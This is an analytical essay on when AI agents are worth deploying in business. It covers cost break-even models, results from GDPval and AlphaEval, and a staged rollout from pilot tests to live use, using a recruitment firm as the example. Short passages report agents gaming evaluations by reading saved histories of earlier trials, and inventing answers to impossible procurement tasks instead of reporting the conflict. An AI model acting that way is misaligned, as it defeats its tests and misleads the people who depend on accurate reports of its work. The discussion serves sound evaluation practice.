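Each xbench task has a TMF target set in advance, and HSG stops making a task harder once an agent meets the target at an acceptable cost. Capability testers write harder questions when models master the old ones, because they can't use a saturated test to distinguish the best models. A buyer doesn't need to rank agents that are all good enough. If several agents each produce ten acceptable shortlists out of ten, for example, a recruitment firm can choose the cheapest.

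GDPx takes its tasks from professional fields but follows the capability testers' policy. Kan and colleagues call difficulty its most notable feature. The best model scored 12% when the test came out on 1 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November. These low scores leave plenty of room to compare future models, but they don't help a law firm decide whether to delegate its ordinary contract reviews. On GDPx's website, Kan and colleagues also chart score against average cost per task, on an axis from $1 to $50. Like xbench's chart, theirs shows how agents perform at different costs, but it has no curve for what buyers accept.

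A fixed target can become too low. If every recruitment firm uses agents, clients may start to expect a shortlist within a day, and they may pay less for it. HSG would then have to revise its targets and prices even if the tasks stayed the same.

Testers should also keep running tasks that agents have passed, because newer models sometimes do worse than older ones. After Epoch AI dropped its chart-making task, for example, its test could no longer detect a decline in that skill. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on a coding index, partly because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

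### A 40-minute task

We can work out the break-even point for a single task, using invented figures. An expert who earns $60 an hour needs 40 minutes for the task, so it costs $40. An agent run costs $3, and having someone check the result costs another $10. If the result isn't acceptable, the expert does the task from scratch.

Let p be the probability that the agent's work is acceptable. The firm always pays $13 for the run and the check, and pays the expert's $40 only when the agent fails, so the expected cost is

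13 + (1 − p) × 40 dollars.

This is less than $40 when p is above 13/40, or 32.5%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time brings the cost down to $29, while one that succeeds 20% of the time raises it to $45. (Here p is the share of results that the firm can use, which may be far below an average rubric score.)

Checking accounts for most of the $13, so a cheaper model lowers the threshold by a smaller percentage than it lowers the cost of a run. On Artificial Analysis's general index, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, a model about two months older, at about 15% of the cost per task. A price cut of that size would reduce the $3 run to 45 cents, but the agent would still have to succeed 26% of the time, and even a free agent would need to succeed 25% of the time. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If that continues, checking will soon account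 for nearly all the cost of using an agent for a task like this one.

The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. If the expert can repair the agent's draft for $15 instead of starting again, the cost is at most $28, and the agent saves money even if every draft needs repair. This is one reason not to dismiss agents that fail every task on a strict standard, as agents did on Epoch AI's own work. However, Hong and colleagues point out that somebody has to find every mistake before repairing it. That can take longer than deciding whether to reject a draft.

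Another option is to run the agent again, which costs another $13 and is worthwhile if the second attempt succeeds more than 32.5% of the time. The success rate on second attempts is probably lower than the agent's rate on all tasks, because the agent has already failed these tasks once.

The savings must also cover the cost of setting up the agent. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) calculates how many staff hours an AI system must save per job to break even, after subtracting time for checks and rework. With $100,000 in fixed costs, $100 in running costs per job and staff at $150 an hour, the break-even saving is 67 hours per job if the firm has ten jobs and 14 hours if it has 50. In the 40-minute example, an agent with a 60% success rate saves $11 per task, so a firm would need about 910 tasks to recover a setup cost of $10,000.

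### What runs and checks cost in practice

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to GDPval's 220 public tasks. An expert took an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's attempt. A GPT-5 run cost less than a dollar. In the table, a figure above one means the model is cheaper than the expert.

| Model | Work rated better than the expert's | Times cheaper, without checking | Times cheaper, with checking and redoing |
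|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o appears to have the largest cost advantage if nobody checks its work, but with checking included, using it costs more than doing without it. Checking reduces GPT-5's cost advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold, leaving a saving of about $54 per task. A model with GPT-5's price breaks even at a success rate of 24%. Current models are much better than these two, but while a review costs $86, no success rate could raise the cost advantage above about fourfold.

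The analysis uses a high standard for success because it assumes that the expert redoes any work that isn't better than their own. If a firm redid only the roughly 29% of GPT-5's losses that other experts rated as bad or worse, the model's success rate would be about 82% and the expected cost would fall from $307 to about $151. The choice of standard, "better than our expert" or "good enough to use", therefore matters far more than the difference between GPT-5 and o3.

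The 109 minutes may overstate how long a review takes, since the graders compared several pieces of work and explained their rankings. But the figure could also be too low, because the graders had no client to answer to and might check more carefully if they were sending the work out. Many firms review human work too, but Patwardhan and colleagues leave out that cost. If the firm in the 40-minute example spends $10 checking its expert's work, the threshold falls from 32.5% to 26%.

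Other figures suggest that running an agent costs much less than paying a person. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that human workers charged $24.79 per task on average, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On the tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. With Claude, the agent would break even at a success rate of about 10% if nobody checked its work. If checking cost the same share of the human price as in GDPval, the agent would need a success rate of about 33%.

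McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives a similar split for a customer-service agent in banking. Human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the agent's variable costs, and the model often accounts for only 20–25%. McKinsey bases these figures on its consulting experience and adds that the model's share can be much larger for work such as writing code.

Coding runs can be expensive. Mantell and Stewart describe a 19-day, $2,600 run on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs. That money would pay the $60-an-hour expert for about 43 hours, so the run could still be a bargain for a program that would take an engineer weeks or months. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. His team works on deep learning,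 though, so the computing bill may include much more than agents.

Costs also vary between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), quoted by the software vendor MightyBot, found that a model can process up to 30 times as much text in one run as in another on the same coding task. A firm that estimates its costs from two or three cheap runs may therefore underestimate them.

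Firms can have a model do some of the checking, but that also costs money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested coding agents with a check at every step. Runs cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as runs without checks when the agent's own model did the checking, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as much when a small local model did it. At three times the price, the $3 run in the example would cost $9. If a person still checked the final result, the automatic checks would have to raise the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points to pay for themselves.

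### Errors that the checker misses

A firm could save the $10 by not checking. *UpBench* (2025), a test based on real labour-market jobs, compares agents alone, agents with human help and people alone. For each, it multiplies the success rate by the value of a success and subtracts the cost. In the 40-minute example, an unchecked agent with a 60% success rate costs $3, and a checked one costs $29 but always ends in acceptable work. The extra $26 raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, so checking is worth paying for if a success is worth more than $65. *UpBench* concludes that agents alone suit low-value tasks, agents with human help suit more valuable ones, and people alone suit those with the highest value or risk.

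People alone would never be the best choice for this agent if checkers caught every error. But suppose the checker catches a share d of the failures, and each missed failure costs the firm L dollars. The expected cost becomes

13 + (1 − p) × (40d + L(1 − d)) dollars.

If the checker catches 90% of failures and each missed failure costs $500, an agent with a 60% success rate costs $47.40 per task. That is a loss of $7.40 per task, compared with a saving of $11 with a perfect checker. The table shows the success rate an agent needs to break even, assuming the expert makes no mistakes.

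| Failures the checker catches | Missed failure costs $500 | Missed failure costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | 55% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

Comparing agents with a perfect professional makes them look worse than they are, because experts also make mistakes. If 5% of the expert's work contains a $500 error that nobody catches, the true cost of using the expert is $65 per task. With a checker who catches 90% of the agent's failures, counting the expert's errors lowers the threshold from 69% to 52%.

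More careful checking can lower the success rate an agent needs to break even. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the chance of catching an error as depending on the checker's effort, which has its own cost. Suppose spending $20 on a check instead of $10 raises the share of failures caught from 90% to 99%. If a missed failure costs $2,000, the break-even success rate falls from 89% to 71%. If it costs only $100, the break-even rate rises from 41% to 58%, because the extra checking costs more than the losses it prevents.

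Whether an agent is good enough or too expensive can depend on how its work is checked. *READY or Not* (2026) treats success rates and operating costs as properties of the agent and its human oversight together. A single TMF target for an agent would have to specify who checks its work and how carefully.

### What the chart leaves out

An average score can hide rare but serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning that the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates exclude the cost of such mistakes. If the 3% applied to every task that GPT-5 didn't win, the model would make a catastrophic mistake on about 1.8% of tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of those mistakes, an average cost of about $30,000 per missed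 mistake would cancel the whole saving.

A small trial is unlikely to reveal errors this rare. *Separating Automation Gains* calculates that after 12 independent tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a firm would need 299 such tasks without a failure.

Some costly errors are also hard to see. Surge AI describes an agent that advised a woman on whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. It correctly said that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax exclusion covering up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed past then. Every statement in the agent's answer was correct, so a checker who only verified those statements would have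 approved it.

Who bears the loss from a mistake also matters. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assigns separate losses to the worker and the institution when a task fails. A recruiter under pressure to finish might send a shortlist after only a glance, while the firm would bear most of the loss from an invented job history. The recruiter would then have reason to check less than the firm wants. Clients may also refuse an agent's work at any price if nobody will accept liability for it, and a curve based on experts' pay wouldn't show this.

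Delay can make an agent unattractive even when it saves money. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Suppose the agent in the invented example also takes 40 minutes and the check takes ten. With a 60% success rate, the firm waits an average of 66 minutes for acceptable work, and 90 minutes when the agent fails, compared with 40 if the expert does the task from the start. The delay matters if a client is waiting on the phone, but not if the agent works overnight.

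Finally, HSG is an investor, so it may profit from its own judgement of whether a market exists. It chooses the professions, and Chen and colleagues hope that xbench will help them discover "rising stars", products that improve quickly. HSG has good reason to want accurate results for its own use, because it loses money if it backs products that nobody buys. But optimistic published targets could attract customers and other investors to companies it has already backed. Buyers could judge the targets better if HSG published the prices and checking costs behind them.

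*Agent经济学拐点*, a Chinese business-news report by 赵, covers an analysis by Fabrizio Serafini, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. He estimates that an agent that operates a computer costs about $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for outsourced workers in India. The best agent completed 85% of the tasks on a standard test, but Serafini warns that this doesn't make it ready for production. If the agent works at the same pace as a person, costs $7 an hour and leaves 15% of the work for the $10 worker to redo, the total is $8.50 an hour. That is $1.50 less than the worker alone would cost, enough to pay for nine minutes of checking per hour of work.

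## From a test set to live work

If an agent's estimated costs look acceptable, a recruitment firm can introduce it in five stages, each closer than the last to the real job of producing shortlists for clients.

| Stage | What the firm measures | When the agent moves on | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot set | Whether the tasks are fair and the agent can do some of them | Experts agree on the marks, and success looks close to the break-even rate | The success rate, except roughly |
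| Larger offline evaluation | Success on each kind of vacancy, over repeated runs | Success is clearly above break-even for the vacancies that staff will delegate | Whether the test resembles current work |
| Silent running | The agent's work on live requests, which nobody uses | Experts find it usable about as often as in the offline evaluation | What happens when people act on it |
| Limited release with human approval | Quality and working time of staff and agent together | Staff save time, and second reviewers find few missed errors | How good the work is when nobody checks all of it |
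| Full use with monitoring | Corrections, complaints, incidents and eventual hires | It stays here, but goes back a stage if results get worse | How it would do on work that staff never give it |

These conditions are a reasonable default for work in which a mistake can reach a client, but they are not an industry standard. A firm that uses an agent only for internal notes could skip a stage or two.

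### The first 20 to 50 tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough for a small set to detect. Teams that wait too long to write these tasks have to work out what counts as success from a running system.

A pilot tests the tasks as well as the agent. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently give the same verdict, and recommends writing a reference solution to prove that the task can be solved. If a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, Anthropic suspects the task first. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, before one of Anthropic's researchers found faults in the test. The grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some results varied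 at random, so no agent could reproduce them exactly. The same model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive harness.

The pilot should also include cases where the agent should hold back. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it used some questions that need a search and others that Claude should answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have produced an agent that searches for almost everything. A recruitment firm could likewise include a few vacancies with no suitable candidate, to see whether the agent reports this or fills the list anyway.

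Thirty tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the agent completes 24 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. If it completes 240 out of 300, the range narrows to 75% to 84%.

### New abilities and regressions

Anthropic recommends that tests of new abilities start with a low pass rate. Regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it could before, should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any decline is a warning. Once an agent reliably passes a task that tests a new ability, the task can "graduate" to the regression tests.

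Anthropic doesn't specify how many passes a task needs before it graduates, but the number matters. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing it three times in a row. If three passes in a row are enough, many such tasks will enter the regression set and then fail one run in five, even though nothing has changed. Requiring ten in a row would let in only 11% of them.

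Even a well-chosen regression set produces false alarms. If the set has 50 tasks and the agent passes each one 98% of the time, an unchanged agent will fail at least one task in 64% of test rounds. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, therefore recommends following the overall pass rate over time. The firm could, for example, investigate only when four or more of the 50 tasks fail. An unchanged agent would trigger an investigation about 2% of the time, while one whose pass rate had fallen to 90% would trigger it 75% of the time. Some failures should still be investigated after a single case, such as when an agent sends client files to a stranger for the first time.

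In Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, the tests run on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's written instructions, because those instructions affect its behaviour as much as code does. If a change lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before it takes effect.

### Eight runs at 80%

A firm also needs to know how consistent an agent is. Anthropic describes two measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.99%, while pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

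Pass@8 is the right figure when the good attempt is easy to pick out, as it sometimes is for code that has automated tests. It is a poor guide to recruitment, because a headhunter who has to read eight shortlists to find the good one saves little time. Pass^8 matters when an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time, such as when eight customers ask about the same refund rule. For a firm that runs the agent once on each vacancy, the ordinary success rate determines whether it breaks even.

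Testers can't calculate either measure from the average alone, because the runs may not be independent. The table shows three agents that each succeed in 80% of all runs.

| Where the 80% comes from | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | Almost 100% | 17% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, and half succeed 60% of the time | Almost 100% | 51% |
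| Eight tasks in ten always succeed, and two never do | 80% | 80% |

Running the first agent again after a failure usually works. Running the third again never does, but the firm can learn which vacancies that agent fails and give those to a headhunter. The firm must run each test task several times to find out which kind of agent it has.

These figures are for the same task repeated. If a client instead has eight different vacancies, and nobody can tell in advance which ones an agent will fail, the chance that all eight shortlists are good is 17% for each of the three agents.

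### AlphaEval: from company requirements to tests

A larger offline evaluation needs tasks that resemble the work a business wants done. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval* with seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. The team came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the start-up accelerator MiraclePlus and other organisations.

The team first chose companies with real requirements, relevant experts and data they were willing to share in anonymised form. It then spent about a month with each company to find out what the work involved. One company had asked for an agent to convert Word documents about clinical trials into a structured data format. In meetings, the team learned that the agent would have to identify the phase of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each patient visit, match them to the fields of a form and check them against one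 another. The team and the company then negotiated which part of the work could be tested on its own, such as calculating when each visit may take place.

Next, the team turned each requirement into a package containing the request, the input files, the settings and a grading program. Experts supplied or checked the reference answers, using real business decisions where they could. Finally, the team tried the tasks on leading agents and revised the tasks with the companies, usually over three or four rounds.

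Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the requests as vague as the originals, leaving out rules that the companies had thought too obvious to write down. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice that a task description should make clear everything the grader checks. A fair compromise is to leave a rule unstated only if a competent professional would know it or could find it in the files, so that the test doesn't reward lucky guesses.

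| Field | Tasks | Example | Main grading method | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | Report on what became of well-funded AI agent start-ups | LLM judge with a weighted rubric | 62.0 | 76.4 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | Choose hardware from a list of 2,000 priced items | Program that checks constraints and cost | 61.7 | 88.1 |
| Software engineering | 11 | Build a mobile app for reading poetry | Automated browser that tries the app's functions | 56.3 | 71.0 |
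| Finance and investment | 22 | Write a market report from a start-up's business plan | LLM judge and checks of structure | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | Calculate the permitted dates of clinical-trial visits | LLM judge and numerical checks | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Human resources | 11 | Choose six of 24 applicants for interview | Comparison with the real interview decisions | 30.0 | 38.9 |

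Every task combines at least two kinds of check into a score out of 100, using weights set by experts. The overall score is the average of the six fields' scores, so the 11 recruitment tasks together count as much as the 23 in procurement.

Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest overall score, 64.4. The same model scored 61.9 in Cursor, 61.3 in GitHub Copilot and 53.5 in Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 54.9 in GitHub Copilot but 39.5 in Claude Code.

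They conclude that the product matters as much as the model, but their results are less clear. Changing the product moved a model's score by up to 15 points, while the six models' scores spanned 25 points in Claude Code, the only product that ran all of them.

The ranking at the top is also less certain than it looks. Lu and colleagues ran the leading combination three times and report a 95% confidence interval of 62.6 to 66.2, but that is the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The usual calculation for three runs gives about 59.9 to 69.0, a range that includes the same model's scores in Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

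Claude Opus 4.6 was also the LLM judge. On 1,000 rubric decisions, it agreed with a strict expert 85.0% of the time and with a lenient one 89.7%, while the two experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. It was therefore about as consistent as a second expert, though somewhat lenient. Bias towards its own work can't fully explain its lead, because it also came first in procurement, where programs did most of the grading.

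The recruitment result is worse than it looks. If the accelerator interviewed six of the 24 applicants, an agent picking six at random would score 25 on average. The average across the recruitment tasks was 30, and the best combination reached 39. Other tasks may have had different numbers of applicants, so 25 is only a rough yardstick. Another recruiter might not have chosen the same six, and an agent that picks a good applicant the accelerator overlooked is marked wrong. Judging the agents fairly would require giving a few recruiters the same CVs and seeing how closely their choices matched the accelerator's.

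### What went wrong in AlphaEval

Lu and colleagues found six kinds of failure. In the clinical tasks, an agent misidentified the first day of a trial and then miscalculated every later visit. In recruitment, agents could extract qualifications from a CV but were poor at inferring softer qualities, such as a passion for new technology. Agents scored two to three times as high on tasks with measurable criteria as on those that required an overall judgement.

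Agents had problems finding information in research tasks. When asked about the latest funding round of Harvey AI, a legal technology company, Opus 4.6 gave figures from an older round. It put the company's value at about $3 billion instead of $8 billion and did not warn that the information might be out of date. Agents also tended to miss bad news, because ordinary searches mostly turned up success stories.

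Long reports sometimes contradicted themselves. One gave the size of a market as $50 billion and, two pages later, as $80 billion. Other agents did reasonable analysis but delivered it in a format the company couldn't use.

The most worrying failure for a buyer occurred in procurement. When the requirements conflicted and no solution existed, most agents invented a "best effort" answer instead of reporting the conflict. A recruiting agent that behaved the same way would fill a shortlist with unsuitable people when nobody met the client's conditions. That is a good reason to include some vacancies in the pilot set that no candidate can fill.

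Lu and colleagues also report experts' estimates that the 94 tasks would take professionals 2,420 hours and cost between $154,000 and $231,000. They multiply scores by prices to calculate that the best combination delivers $110,000 to $165,000 of this value. But this method treats a report that scores 60 as worth 60% of a finished one, when a client might pay nothing for it.

AlphaEval is an offline evaluation, despite its subtitle, *Evaluating Agents in Production*. Its tasks came from live businesses, but the agents worked in sealed software environments and no customer received the results. The models date from early 2026, so current ones would probably score higher, but the method is likely to remain useful for longer than the scores.

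Offline tests also leave out much of the work around a task. Hua and colleagues point out that a SWE-bench score doesn't separately measure clarifying requirements, reviewing code, planning a release or reversing one that goes wrong.

### Silent running beside staff

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the agent receives live requests at the same time as staff, but nobody uses its output. Anthropic doesn't include this stage in its overview of evaluation methods, but shadow mode suits recruitment because a firm can see how the agent handles current vacancies without risking a client's trust.

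The firm should ask a second headhunter which lists are fit to send, without saying whether the agent or the first headhunter made each one. This is better than just counting how often the two pick the same people, since different lists may both be good. If 80% of the agent's lists were usable in the offline evaluation but only 55% are usable now, the offline tasks probably don't resemble current work. The firm should then add recent vacancies to the test set before going further.

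The agent must not see the headhunter's work. If staff save their shortlists in a shared folder while the agent is still running, it may find and copy them. Anthropic saw something similar in offline tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the saved history of earlier trials. The firm should also prevent the agent from sending messages, or candidates may hear from both the headhunter and the agent.

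That restriction is also the main weakness of silent running. A good headhunter might ask the client whether experience abroad is essential, and the reply would change the search. The silent agent can't ask, so the firm doesn't learn how well the agent would have used the answer. The firm also can't see how staff would behave if they had the agent's shortlist.

### When staff approve the agent's work

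In a limited release, the agent's shortlists go to clients only after a headhunter approves them. The firm can record how many shortlists the headhunter approves, how much editing they need and how long the whole process takes. It might begin with one kind of vacancy and a few clients who have agreed to take part.

A high approval rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because people tend to go along with an agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent. Each specialist made four analytical decisions and then recommended whether to extend or end a policy. For each of these five choices, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

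On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The trial shows that an expert's approval is weak evidence that they would have reached the same judgement alone. It doesn't show that reviewers would approve an invented job history, because both options were defensible and following the agent wasn't a mistake. To find out how often headhunters would agree with the agent, the firm could ask them to choose their own candidates for a random sample of vacancies before they see its list. A second reviewer could also check some approved shortlists to estimate how many errors the first one missed.

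### Measuring people with agents

During a limited release, the firm measures how a headhunter and an agent perform together. The result depends both on how well the agent does alone and on how long the headhunter spends checking and repairing its work. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the time people and AI need together as a separate quantity and argues that good data on it are lacking.

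An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves what people can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use it, so good scores on coding tests did not guarantee that AI would help them.

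That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and the trial proved difficult to repeat. A larger one began in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate AI's benefit. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and they couldn't reliably measure working time when developers ran several agents at once. METR (2026) adds that some developers favour tasks that suit AI when they have agents.

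METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't pick one that suited AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI.

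Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the comparison doesn't show how much faster either model makes people than working without AI, or how well Fable 5 would have done by itself.

One task can't show how much faster research in general becomes. If similar tasks took up half of a researcher's week and the rest took as long as before, making those tasks 1.8 times faster would make the whole week's work only about 1.3 times faster. The measure also depends on how quickly results improve. If most of the gains on this task come in the first few hours, a small difference in the final running time could correspond to several hours of work. The pilot is mainly valuable for its method, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

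A recruitment firm could use the same method by randomly assigning incoming vacancies to headhunters with either the current agent or a new one, then comparing how long they take to produce a shortlist that a second headhunter would send. Without random assignment, headhunters might give the new agent the easy vacancies, which would make it look better than it is.

When staff save time and second reviewers find few missed errors, the firm can stop checking every shortlist for that type of vacancy. It could begin with routine vacancies and keep full approval for senior ones. Missed errors may be rare, so a short run of good results isn't enough to justify fewer checks.

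### What live use adds

Once the agent is in full use, the firm sees how it handles inputs that were not in the test. A job site may change its layout, or clients may start asking for skills that hardly existed a year ago. The firm also learns unwritten preferences from staff corrections and discovers, through incidents, rare mistakes that a few hundred test tasks are likely to miss.

Live records don't include correct answers, though. If nobody complains about a shortlist, it may have been excellent, or the client may have gone to another firm. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and leans towards severe problems. It also recommends reading a sample of the agent's transcripts every week.

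Companies with heavy traffic can use an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of the agent and compares the results. Anthropic estimates that this takes days or weeks. A recruitment firm would need about 900 vacancies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in usable shortlists from 80% to 85%. At 20 vacancies a week, that would take about 90 weeks. For most firms, repeated offline tests are a more practical way to choose between two versions.

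Selection is another serious problem, because staff decide what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of easy vacancies and 40% of hard ones. If headhunters give it nine easy vacancies for every hard one, it succeeds 85% of the time. If they later trust it with equal numbers of each, its success rate falls to 65%, even though the agent is as good as before. The same effect makes the internal task data that OpenAI and Google have published harder to interpret. The headhunting firm can reduce this effect by recording how hard each vacancy looks before anyone decides who will handle it, and by assigning some vacancies at random.

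The most important outcomes also arrive late. A client may take two months to hire someone and another six to find out whether the choice was good. By then, the firm may be using a different model. The firm can use earlier signs, such as whether the client interviews anyone on the shortlist. But it should check later whether those signs predicted successful hires, because an agent could get better at producing impressive shortlists without leading to better hires.

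The companies that use or sell agents hold most of the records, and they have good reasons not to publish them: the records contain clients' names and candidates' histories. Lu and colleagues found that even their partners hesitated to share grading criteria, which can reveal what a company knows about its trade. Outsiders therefore see mainly the results companies choose to release, and should expect sellers to release the flattering ones. A buyer can ask a seller for the success rate on all delegated work, including abandoned runs.

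Changing the model changes the agent, so what a firm has learned about it may no longer hold. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria. A firm with a good offline test set can test a new model within days, then run it silently alongside the old one for a short time before switching.

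### Turning failures into tests

Live failures are also a good source of new test tasks. Suppose an agent puts a general manager on a shortlist a month after he retired. The firm should save the client's request and the web pages as they stood that day, because the pages will change. It should then write a check that everyone on the list still holds the job the agent claims. Before using the task, the firm should confirm that the current agent fails it and that a headhunter's answer passes.

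At first, the new task measures something the agent can't yet do. Once a fix works reliably, the task joins the regression tests. In Anthropic's guide to continuous testing, every incident leads to such a test, and the team responsible for the incident writes it. An example from an insurer's customer portal is named "status-no-pii-in-logs", after the rule that personal information shouldn't appear in the system's logs.

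A fix may work only for the saved case. If someone tells the agent to leave out that particular manager, it will pass the test but still list the next retired candidate. The firm can guard against this by writing several variants of the case, such as a candidate who has changed employers or whose company has closed, and hiding some of them from whoever fixes the agent.

Everyday corrections can become tests too. The newsletter company Every (2026) is building a personal benchmark for each employee from the corrections they already give AI, including comma placement. Its head of evaluations ran his own benchmark and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. A recruitment firm should be more selective, because two headhunters may correct the same shortlist in opposite ways. A correction should become a rule for every agent only if the headhunters agree on it.

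A test set built from failures doesn't show how often the agent succeeds in live use. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the firm collects only its failures, it will score close to zero on them. Suppose a fix then solves 80% of the collected failures and the same share of new ones. The agent would score about 80% on the set, while its live success rate would rise from 90% to 98%. The firm therefore needs both a set of past failures, to prevent their return, and a random sample of recent work, to estimate the success rate.

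Both sets need new marks when standards change. Several of Lu and colleagues' partner companies demanded better work as agents improved during the project. If headhunters start rejecting shortlists they would have approved last spring, the acceptance rate will fall even though the agent is no worse. The firm can check whether standards have changed by asking the headhunters to mark some of last spring's shortlists again, without showing them the dates or the old marks.
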